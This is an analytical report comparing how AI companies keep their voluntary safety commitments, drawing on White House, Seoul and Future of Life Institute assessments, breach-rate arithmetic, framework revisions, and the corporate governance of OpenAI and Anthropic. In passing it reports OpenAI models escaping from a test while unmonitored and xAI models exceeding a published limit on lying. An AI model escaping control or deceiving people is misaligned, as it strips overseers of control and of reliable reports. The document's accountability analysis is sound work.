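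## How do the companies rank when judged on the same promises?

The fairest first comparison uses promises that many companies made in the same words, and the best candidates are the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. Ranking the companies by how many rules they broke would be unfair because each company wrote most of its own. For example, Anthropic broke a rule in 2024 by finishing a round of tests three days late, while a company with no deadline could have taken another year without breaking any rule.

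The White House commitments don't apply equally to every company that signed them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July 2023 version covered models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", while the version that eight more companies signed in September covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Cohere, which signed in September, had therefore committed to report on every new flagship, even one far weaker than GPT-4, while OpenAI, which signed in July, could argue that it didn't have to report on a model weaker than a rival's.

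### The White House scorecard

The study covers 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The reporting commitment, for example, became seven indicators, including whether a company reports its model's limitations and whether it reports its safety tests.

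A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors.

| Company | Points out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% |
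| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 | 66.7% |
| IBM | 16 | 53.3% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43.3% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 | 36.7% |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3% |

The average score in the published results is 53.3%, though the figure in the abstract ranges from 52% to 54% across versions. The paper lists Adobe's score as 36.7%, but its group averages are consistent only with a score of 50%.

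The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17%. This commitment had three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Together, the 16 companies earned eight of 48 possible points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two each, and eleven companies got none.

#### Why silence counts as failure

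A company scored zero if the researchers found no public evidence that it had kept a promise, whatever it did in private. The eleven zeros therefore don't show that those companies left their weights unprotected. Suppose Halden AI, the invented company from the first section, has excellent security but never describes it. Halden would score 0 out of 3, while a rival that has worse security but describes it in detail on its website could score 2.

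Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the reporting commitment required companies to publish anything, and that full openness about security could help thieves. They defend the rule because the companies made these promises publicly and said they supported transparency. Each indicator for weight security was also met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without much danger. These are good reasons to expect companies to explain themselves, but a zero under this rule means only "not shown", so the study can't distinguish broken promises from undocumented ones.

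The scoring could also be generous. Four indicators concern labels for AI-generated audio and images, and companies with no models that generate either got all four points automatically, as many as Apple earned in total. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute.

More importantly, the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did something that contradicted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The researchers also ignored leaks and press reports. They gave OpenAI full marks for testing, although in July 2024 Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted an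 OpenAI whistleblower as saying that the company squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into one week and "basically failed at the process."

The same article shows how much a company's rating depends on the standard used. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. He complained that OpenAI's rewards for reporting flaws excluded problems with its models. Five months later, the researchers gave OpenAI both points for such rewards. Either OpenAI had changed the programme or the researchers applied a more lenient test than his.

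#### Who scored well

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, scored highest. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks, but one point is worth only 3.3 percentage points, so it explains little of the gap. The July 2023 signatories also scored higher than the September group (69.0% against 44.6%).

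This may be partly because some promises were a poor fit for the later signatories. A company that mostly builds products on other developers' models has few weights of its own to protect. The researchers recommend writing separate commitments for companies with different roles, stating what evidence would show that a company had kept each one, and requiring regular public reports. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matches its commitments to its actions, but they don't treat the page as proof that the company kept those commitments.

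OpenAI ranked first, one point ahead of Anthropic, but that gap means little because the two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of all the scores. OpenAI lost points for its reporting of limitations and appropriate uses. It also lost the point for showing that it had empowered its trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection earned.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

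The White House scorecard leaves out xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers, which never signed those commitments. The Future of Life Institute covers them in its Summer 2026 index of nine companies. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six categories, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the categories they knew best, and could weight the indicators within each category as they saw fit. The overall score, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, is the average of the six category scores.

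| Company | Grade | Score | Score in December 2025 | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | C- | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | D- | C- | D |
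| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F | D- |

The scores are more informative than the letter grades or ranks. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points. In December, only 0.07 points separated xAI in fourth place from Meta in sixth, which is close to a tie. By June, the gap between them was 0.67 points, which is substantial. xAI's letter grade fell in four of the six categories, and it didn't answer the survey for the first time since the first edition.

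Existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, was the weakest category. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest grade, a D+, and six companies failed.

Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded and runs Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel publicly rejected OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex. The institute says it chose reviewers who had no conflicts of interest. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators also reward companies for answering the institute's survey and endorsing the statement on superintelligence that it organised. These choices probably lowered the sceptical companies' scores somewhat, but two indicators out of 37 can't explain the large gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

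Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. It said its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that it is also risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. The objection is partly fair for benchmarks that test a model without those controls. But it doesn't explain the missing safety framework, which Mistral had promised whether or not its weights were open.

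#### The retreat from pause pledges

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ in December to B- in June, although the company had removed its pause pledge in between. Part of the change may come from the panel, which had gained a member. But the reviewers were also grading the current policy, which has detailed thresholds and outside reviews, and a company can replace a strict promise with a thorough document that promises less. A grade for the quality of a policy therefore doesn't measure whether the company kept its earlier promises.

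The index has one indicator that directly tracks the Seoul commitments. It lists Anthropic and Meta as having "substantially implemented" their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. Anthropic's entry is weak evidence because it comes from the company's own survey answer. The Future of Life Institute concedes it can't verify companies' claims and must assume their official reports are truthful.

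### Four promises, company by company

The Midas Project made the first attempt to grade companies on the Seoul commitments alone. In its February 2025 tracker, the group found that ten of the sixteen original signatories fell short of the full text. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group counted Meta among the ten, despite its publishing a framework on time, because it was judging whether the contents met the Seoul text. It also found every company's risk thresholds vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

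None of the three exercises records what happened when a promise came due, so the table below applies four tests to ten Seoul signatories. It covers events up to early December 2026 and draws on cases from earlier sections.

- **Framework on time.** Did the company publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit? METR had counted those of Amazon and Cohere by March, so they were a few weeks late at most, and the table gives them the benefit of the doubt.
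- **System card at release.** Did a card come out with each major model? The White House and Seoul texts set no deadline, so a late card counts as disputed, not broken.
- **Own framework followed.** Did the company do what its own policy required?
- **Pause pledge in force.** Does the company's framework still contain the pledge it made in Seoul, covering both development and release? A company that never adopted the whole pledge counts as having weakened it.

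"Disputed" also covers cases in which the wording leaves the answer open and nobody has pressed the point.

| Company | Framework on time | System card at release | Own framework followed | Pause pledge in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Kept | Disputed: one card late, one missing | Disputed: safeguards, monitoring and risk tiers | Weakened: may loosen safeguards if a rival does |
| Anthropic | Kept | Kept: no late card on record | Broken: small testing lapses, which it reported | Weakened: removed |
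| Google DeepMind | Kept | Disputed: one card 22 days late | Disputed: the Deep Think update | Weakened: no longer mentions a hold |
| Meta | Kept | Kept, though the Llama 4 card was thin | Disputed: full report on an open model delayed | Weakened: vaguer wording |
| xAI | Disputed: only a draft | Disputed: Grok 4's card over a month late | Broken: exceeded its limit on lying twice | Weakened: dropped its numerical limits |
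| Microsoft | Kept | Unknown | Unknown | Kept, as of December 2025 |
| Amazon | Kept | Unknown | Unknown | Weakened: covers release only |
| Cohere | Kept | Unknown | Unknown | Weakened: never adopted |
| Mistral | Broken: none published | Unknown | Unknown: no public framework | Unknown: no public framework |
| Z.ai | Broken: none published | Unknown | Unknown: no public framework | Unknown: no public framework |

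xAI has the worst record of the first five companies in the table. It is the only one of the five with no promise marked "kept", and the promise it broke involved a published number. Mistral and Z.ai failed the easiest test, which was only to publish a document.

The other four are hard to rank. Anthropic is marked "broken" on one promise where OpenAI and Google are marked "disputed", but its lapses were small and it reported them itself. The disputes over OpenAI involve much more serious matters, including models that escaped from a test while the company wasn't monitoring them. A ranking by number of "broken" marks would still put Anthropic below OpenAI.

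Microsoft has no bad marks, but half of its cells are unknown. The first five rows have no unknown cells, while 12 of the 20 cells in the last five rows, from Microsoft to Z.ai, are unknown. The table therefore can't show that Microsoft keeps its promises better than Anthropic does.

The last column shows the least difference among the first five companies, since all of them have weakened their pledges. xAI isn't among the four companies the index lists as having done so, but it dropped its limits on 30 June, after evidence collection for the index had ended. The changes also differ in degree. Anthropic gave up a general obligation to pause, while Meta's framework still implies one.

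### Where the rankings agree

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the top three in both the White House study and the 2026 index. xAI and Mistral score poorly in every assessment that includes them. These results are fairly reliable because the rankings agree despite using different methods and covering different years.

However, the agreement between the White House study and the index covers only the four companies that appear in both: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Both rank Google third and Meta last, but they order the top two differently. Both also give higher scores to companies that publish a lot, so the rankings could be similar because the same companies are forthcoming.

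The differences mostly come from what each exercise measures:

| Exercise | What it mainly measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| White House study | Disclosure | Promises kept in private, and conduct that contradicts a disclosure |
| Future of Life Institute index | Quality of policy and disclosure, with some conduct | Whether a good policy replaced a stricter one |
| Seoul tracker | Whether published policies met the Seoul text | Everything after February 2025 |
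| Table of four promises | Conduct | Lapses that nobody has discovered |

Current harms is the index category closest to measuring conduct. It includes safety benchmarks and companies' responses to serious incidents, and companies rank differently in it than they do overall. Meta, fourth overall, got a D- in this category, while Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no safety frameworks, each got a C-. One reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. The conduct at issue didn't break any of the four promises above, but someone choosing a chatbot for a child may reasonably care more about it than about the promises.

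The evidence on whether companies keep their promises supports sorting them into two groups more firmly than ranking them from first to last. xAI, Mistral and Z.ai clearly failed to keep promises that were easy to check. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta met the Seoul deadline and publish much more, but each has since loosened its most demanding promise. There is too little evidence on Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere to place them in either group.

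### The auditors due by 31 December

A new common test is weeks away. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

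The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. The Chinese financial news report *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (CFi.CN, 2026) adds that a plan for technical controls, including those for cybersecurity and biosecurity, is also due by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have also set January dates for board reviews.

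The companies face no penalty for missing any of these dates, but this is a better test than most of the earlier promises because all six have the same deadline for the same two steps, and on 1 January anyone can ask each of them who its auditor is. The answers will also show whether xAI's parent differs from the others on a promise that no company wrote for itself alone.

Hiring an auditor is much easier than making one independent. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that payments from Google DeepMind and OpenAI limited the independence of their outside testers. An auditor chosen and paid by the company could have the same problem. METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest what to look for, because they drew on the internal risk report and criticised the company publicly. Hiring an auditor who sees only public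 documents, or who can report only to the company, would meet the deadline but tell outsiders little about whether the company keeps its promises.

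## Do companies with more detailed promises only look worse?

Anthropic has admitted to more breaches than Google, Meta or Microsoft, but it has also promised more than any of them. A list of broken promises will include a company that misses its own precise deadlines and leave out one that set none, even if the first company tests its models more often and more thoroughly. Other companies may then conclude that they should promise nothing anyone could check, which would make commitments vaguer across the industry.

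*Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, lists inconsistent statements and broken promises by the major developers, but doesn't adjust for how many promises each one made. Some entries involve no promise. One compares Dario Amodei's warnings about large-scale destruction with what ControlAI describes as lobbying against the enforcement of safety standards in California.

### Breaches and breach rates

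The number of breaches the public can expect to hear about is N × p × d, where:

- N is the number of checkable commitments that came due in the period;
- p is the chance that the company breaks any one of them;
- d is the chance that a breach becomes known.

Only p measures how well a company keeps its word. Dividing breaches by the number of checkable commitments that came due gives the breach rate, which corrects for differences in N. The table compares three invented companies.

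| Company | Commitments due | Known breaches | Breach rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 6 | 10% | 4–21% |
| B | 5 | 3 | 60% | 15–95% |
| C | 0 | 0 | Undefined | None |

Company A has twice as many breaches as Company B but only one-sixth the breach rate. Company C has no breaches because it made no checkable promises, so its breach rate is undefined.

The last column gives the range of underlying rates that fit each record reasonably well. A company that normally breaks 15% of its promises would still break three or more out of five about one time in forty, so B could be a fairly reliable company that had a bad year. B is still probably worse than A. If both had the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. But if one of B's three breaches turned out to be a disputed lapse, B's record would be two out of five, and that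 probability would rise to 11%. Most of the real cases in this report are disputed, so how a single case is classified can decide the result.

The breach rate also doesn't correct for d, the share of breaches that outsiders learn about. A fourth company, D, might have 60 commitments due and break 12 of them, but publish so little that outsiders hear of only three. Its known breach rate would be 5%, half the 10% rate of Company A, which reported all six of its breaches, even though D broke twice as many commitments.

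### How detailed the real promises are

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, measured how much the twelve published safety frameworks commit companies to doing. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria, many borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A company gets 0% on a criterion that its framework never mentions, 100% for an exemplary treatment, and a lower score for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will".

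The study assesses only what the companies wrote, so it will score a company with good practices and a thin document too low, and one that ignores a detailed document too high. The researchers point out that nobody outside can tell these cases apart without independent audits. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

The best score was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because the frameworks use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most use phrases such as "as appropriate" for big decisions like pausing development, and many include promises to develop unspecified safeguards later. Because outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept such promises, the researchers think the current frameworks are more useful for companies' own learning than for holding them to account.

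The number of commitments in a framework is a second measure of its detail. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counted the commitments in each old version of a framework to trace what happened to them when the company revised it. The count includes every statement that commits a company to a practice, from "must" down to "may", so it is larger than N. A Claude model did the first round of coding and Zhu settled the disputed cases, with no second human coder.

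The table shows both measures alongside the White House scores and the cases from earlier sections. It leaves out changes that weakened a company's commitments and gaps in what its framework covers.

| Company | SaferAI score | Commitments counted | White House score | Breaches and missed deadlines | Disputed, alleged or possible lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 61–73 | 80% | 4, all small | 3 |
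| OpenAI | 33% | 41 | 83% | 1, from press reports | 5 |
| G42 | 24% | – | – | None known | None known |
| Meta | 21% | 49 | 67% | None known | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 33–39 | 77% | None known | 2 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 40 | 73% | None known | None known |
| Amazon | 18% | – | 67% | None known | None known |
| xAI | 16% | 42–48 | – | 3 | 2 |
| Nvidia | 16% | – | 50% | None known | None known |
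| Magic | 11% | – | – | None known | None known |
| Naver | 10% | 17 | – | None known | None known |
| Cohere | 8% | – | 43% | None known | None known |

SaferAI assessed the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the pause pledge, so its 34% doesn't describe the current one.

### Does detail go with better conduct?

Companies with more detailed frameworks tended to do better on the White House commitments. For the eight companies with both scores, the rank correlation is about 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. This comparison avoids the problem with N because Wang and colleagues judged every company on the same 30 indicators. If companies with detailed frameworks were really worse at keeping promises, they should have done badly on these indicators.

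But the White House scores also reward disclosure, so the correlation shows mainly that some companies are more open than others.

The breach records show no clear pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI have the most detailed frameworks and the longest lists of cases, but xAI scored below the median and committed the clearest breach. xAI was exposed by a single number, its limit on how often a model could lie, in a document that was otherwise rather vague. Whether a breach is exposed seems to depend more on the precision of the individual promise than on the length or quality of the whole framework.

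A company can also make more detailed promises than a competitor and score lower on conduct. SaferAI put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, crediting Meta's more explicit promises on modelling threats and monitoring models after release. But AI Lab Watch, which looks at much more than frameworks, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

The seven companies with no known lapses of either kind, from Microsoft to Cohere, don't give us enough evidence to answer the question, because few people check them. SaferAI found that companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. It suggests that the leaders could learn from these companies, or that ambitious promises are easier to publish when a company is under less pressure to carry them out. G42, for instance, promises annual outside audits of its compliance. But a company can easily promise to halt a dangerous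 model when it doesn't have one yet.

So detailed promises go with more disclosure, but nobody has shown that they go with fewer serious breaches, or with more.

### How to count a promise

The breach rate depends on what counts as one commitment, and people may disagree about that. Between late August and November 2025, xAI reported on three new models while its limit on lying was in force, and two of them exceeded it. If each model counts separately, the breach rate is 67%. But two of the three models could run with or without reasoning, and if each mode counts separately, xAI broke the limit two times out of five, or 40%. If the limit counts as a single promise, the rate is 100%.

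Zhu's results also depend on how he counted changes. He measured the share of changes to a framework that a reader could not identify from the company's own account of the revision. This share was 64% when he counted individual commitments and 49% when he grouped them by section.

Easy promises can also distort the comparison, by making a company look better. In the White House study, all 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to attract customers. If company A adds 60 promises of that kind and keeps them all, its breach rate falls from 10% to 5% with no change in its conduct. Gallagher raises a similar worry about audits. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the separate framework it wrote for California's law, but she thinks that is because Anthropic designed the framework to make an audit easy to pass.

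Giving more weight to important promises would help, and most people would agree that failing to monitor a model during a hacking test matters more than finishing a round of tests three days late. But there is no agreed figure for how much more. Anthropic looks worse than OpenAI if the two failures count equally, but OpenAI looks much worse if one monitoring failure counts as much as ten late tests. With only a handful of cases on record, describing each one is more honest than adding them up.

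The company also influences which promises come due. A duty to install stronger safeguards applies only once the company declares that a model has crossed a threshold. GovAI notes that Anthropic admitted its old policy gave it a reason not to declare this. A company that acted on that reason would have an excellent breach rate, because by its own account its most important promise never came due.

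### Does a weakening count?

Loosening a promise before it comes due also lowers a company's breach rate. Suppose company A drops its ten hardest promises, four of which it would have broken. If nothing else changes, it will break two of its 50 remaining promises next year, or 4%.

The argument about detail also applies to weakened promises, because a company can only weaken a promise it has made. Zhu found 230 cases in which a company weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and 103 of them (45%) were Anthropic's. Dividing the number of cases by the number of commitments in the old version gives a fairer comparison. The table leaves out a revision of xAI's draft that changed one commitment.

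| Revision | Commitments before | Weakened, removed or relocated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 64% |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 81% |
| OpenAI, first version to second | 41 | 30 | 73% |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 52% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 15% |
| Meta, 2025 to 2026 | 49 | 11 | 22% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 40 | 9 | 23% |
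| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 17 | 11 | 65% |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 40% |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 43 | 1 | 2% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 50% |

Anthropic's February 2026 revision is still the worst, followed by OpenAI's April 2025 revision. The number of promises each company started with doesn't explain this ranking.

These counts should be read with caution because every weakening has equal weight, so losing a pledge to stop development counts no more than losing a minor procedural rule. A commitment that became both stricter and looser counts as weakened. Most of Anthropic's smaller revisions are missing because the company had published marked-up copies of them. Zhu traced only one, in which five commitments changed materially.

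A precise promise can also be weakened more than a vague one. One of Google's thresholds once referred to AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates", which leaves little to weaken next time. METR could question Anthropic's report on the speed of its research because Anthropic had set its threshold at a factor of two. When Google reported no significant acceleration in October 2026, its threshold no longer gave a figure to compare that with.

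Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge also raised the question of whether weakening a promise means breaking it. One clause in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, telling a critic that the conditions under which the company "commits to pausing" were "very clear". Hubinger has since maintained that he meant only that the policy specified the conditions, not that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of the policy, replied that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. He also thought the old policy was unworkable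 and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that the company should still answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz largely agrees, and gives the company credit for announcing the change before it had broken the old rule.

Their position is sensible and supports keeping two separate figures. The breach rate measures how often a company broke the rules in force, while the share of commitments it weakened measures how long those rules are likely to last. Adding the two would treat an open amendment like a secret violation. But a low breach rate means little if the company rewrites most of its promises every two years.

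### Is promising little a failing in itself?

Company C has broken no promises, and that may be reasonable if it builds small models that couldn't cause a catastrophe. Flexibility has some value for the leading developers too, because nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards work best, and a rigid rule can distort a company's judgment of its own models, as Karnofsky argued in Anthropic's case.

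Vagueness can be a failing, though, for a company that signed the Seoul commitments, because the signatories promised to set thresholds and explain them. Lack of knowledge only partly excuses it, since most companies could promise far more by copying their rivals. In SaferAI's study, companies had the most room to do this in governance, where the methods are old and well understood. Seven of the twelve companies got 0% for internal audit, which banks and airlines have used for decades.

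A company can also decline to make a promise and explain why. Cohere excludes the risk of AI systems replicating themselves because it considers the research on that danger immature. Critics who disagree can dispute that reason. Cohere's score of 8% still seems a fair measure of how little it has committed to, but it doesn't mean Cohere has broken 92% of its commitments.

According to *Trust but Verify*, one choice California still has to make in applying its law is how detailed frameworks should be. Requiring a minimum level of detail would narrow the differences in N and make vagueness itself a violation. But officials would have to decide what deserves a precise rule, in a field where they know less than the companies.

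### Does counting breaches reward silence?

The table of real companies contains eight breaches and missed deadlines. Six came to light because the company published the evidence. Anthropic listed its own four lapses, and xAI published two test results that exceeded its limit. The other two, xAI's missed deadline for its framework and OpenAI's reported failure to keep its pledge of computing power, became known in other ways. On this evidence, counting breaches makes companies that disclose less look better.

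Saying little helps a company only in some cases, however. When a company has promised to publish something, a missing document is evidence that it broke the promise. Mistral and Z.ai said very little and still failed the simplest test in the Seoul commitments. Critics noticed within days that Google had released its Deep Think update without a report. Silence helps most with promises about what happens inside a company, such as how it guards its models or whether it ran a test properly.

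Those promises are the hardest to check. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and standard external audits don't exist. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from a US advocacy group, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance with its law and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

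Detailed frameworks also tend to make violations easier to discover. SaferAI gave Anthropic high marks for promising outside compliance reviews, a way for staff to report violations anonymously, and no contracts that would stop former employees from raising safety concerns. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for encouraging employees to speak up. A company like Anthropic therefore has more promises to break and a greater chance of being caught when it breaks one, and the two effects multiply.

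It is harder to establish whether companies respond by promising less. Zhu found that three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. A reader could not have identified 70% of these weakenings from the company's own account, compared with 52% of the improvements. But the same companies added 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision, and Anthropic added outside reviews of its risk reports after years of criticism. xAI dropped its limit on lying after breaching it, but its motive is unknown. Fear of bad publicity is one of several possible motives, and legal liability for breaking a published framework is probably a stronger one.

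Treating silence as failure, as the White House study did, has the opposite fault. A better method would report the lowest and highest possible breach rates. Suppose that A has 60 commitments due, with six known breaches, 44 that it can show it kept, and ten whose outcome is unknown. Its breach rate is between 10%, if it kept all ten, and 27%, if it broke them all. D also has 60 due, with three known breaches, 20 that it can show it kept, and 37 unknown, so its rate is between 5% and 67%. Under this method, D's silence makes its score less certain rather than better, and D can narrow the range by publishing more.

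### How much the effect explains

The difference in detail between real companies is much smaller than in the invented example, where A had twelve times as many commitments as B. Anthropic has roughly twice as many commitments as Google by Zhu's count, and its score in SaferAI's study is 1.7 times Google's. The gap in checkable commitments could be wider, since both measures include promises that outsiders couldn't verify.

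For Anthropic, the effect explains nearly all of the apparent difference in clear breaches. If Google had broken its commitments at the same rate as Anthropic, it would be expected to have about two breaches to Anthropic's four, with about a one-in-seven chance of having none. More importantly, Anthropic reported all four itself. Without those reports, it would have no clear breaches on record, like Google and Meta. However, Anthropic has also weakened its commitments most extensively, even after allowing for the number of promises it had made.

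More detailed promises explain less of OpenAI's record. Its framework contained about as many commitments as Google's, yet OpenAI has six cases against it and Google has two. Going by SaferAI's scores, OpenAI's promises are about 1.65 times as detailed, which would account for three or four cases if OpenAI otherwise had the same record as Google. Some of the remainder may be due to chance, and some to OpenAI's openness about the escape in July 2026. But that openness didn't create the disputes over system cards that were late, missing or lacked risk tiers, because anyone could see those problems.

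Differences in detail explain almost nothing about the companies with the worst records. xAI had about as many commitments as OpenAI and fewer than Anthropic. It would have avoided its clearest breaches if it had never published a number, but its limit on lying was lenient enough to be easy to keep. Mistral and Z.ai broke the same dated promise that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta kept, so differences in detail can't account for their failure.

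## Does corporate structure explain the differences?

Corporate structure might explain why xAI broke its own limit on lying and why OpenAI left a dangerous model unmonitored, which the number of promises each company made doesn't explain. OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual structures meant to protect their missions from investors, while one man controls Meta and another controls xAI.

It is hard to tell what explains the differences because only about six companies have public records detailed enough to compare. There are more possible causes than companies, including legal form, voting control, leaders' beliefs, safety staff, business model and release speed. Suppose someone sorts six companies into better and worse records, then checks ten unrelated yes-or-no traits, each as likely to be present as absent. The chance that at least one trait matches the sorting perfectly, in either direction,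 is 27%. Allowing one exception raises it to 92%. Someone would therefore probably find a neat explanation, whether or not it was true.

Two tests can still rule out simple versions of the theory, though they can't prove that structure matters. First, if companies with the same structure have very different records, structure can't be the whole cause. Second, if one company changes its structure, researchers can compare its conduct before and after, while much else about it stays the same.

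### Who can stop a release?

| Company | Legal form | Who chooses most directors | Who could overrule a chief executive who wants to release a model | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board, and possibly the trust | B |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's safety committee, or either board | C |
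| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet's founders, through their votes | Alphabet's leaders; no independent body named | C- |
| Meta | Listed company | Mark Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | D+ |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation | Elon Musk | The board, which Musk can replace | F |

**OpenAI** began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under conditions OpenAI accepted from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the company's directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and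 security, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release.

These terms are strict on paper, but at the time of the restructuring nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly have been overruling themselves. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff body that reviews test results, only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can override. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to take away that power.

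**Anthropic** has the same legal form but a different body above its board. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned share offering, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the board. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and the trustees hold no shares in the company. The seven co-founders will jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including electing the remaining directors.

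It is unclear whether the trust itself could stop a release. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a power to block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, LessWrong, 2026) found that the trust must receive advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which presumably gives its directors time to object.

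The trust also lacked an actual majority on the board for part of 2026. It can fill four of the seven seats, but loops notes that one of its directors resigned in May and the seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. In a tie, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has the deciding vote unless he has a conflict of interest. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

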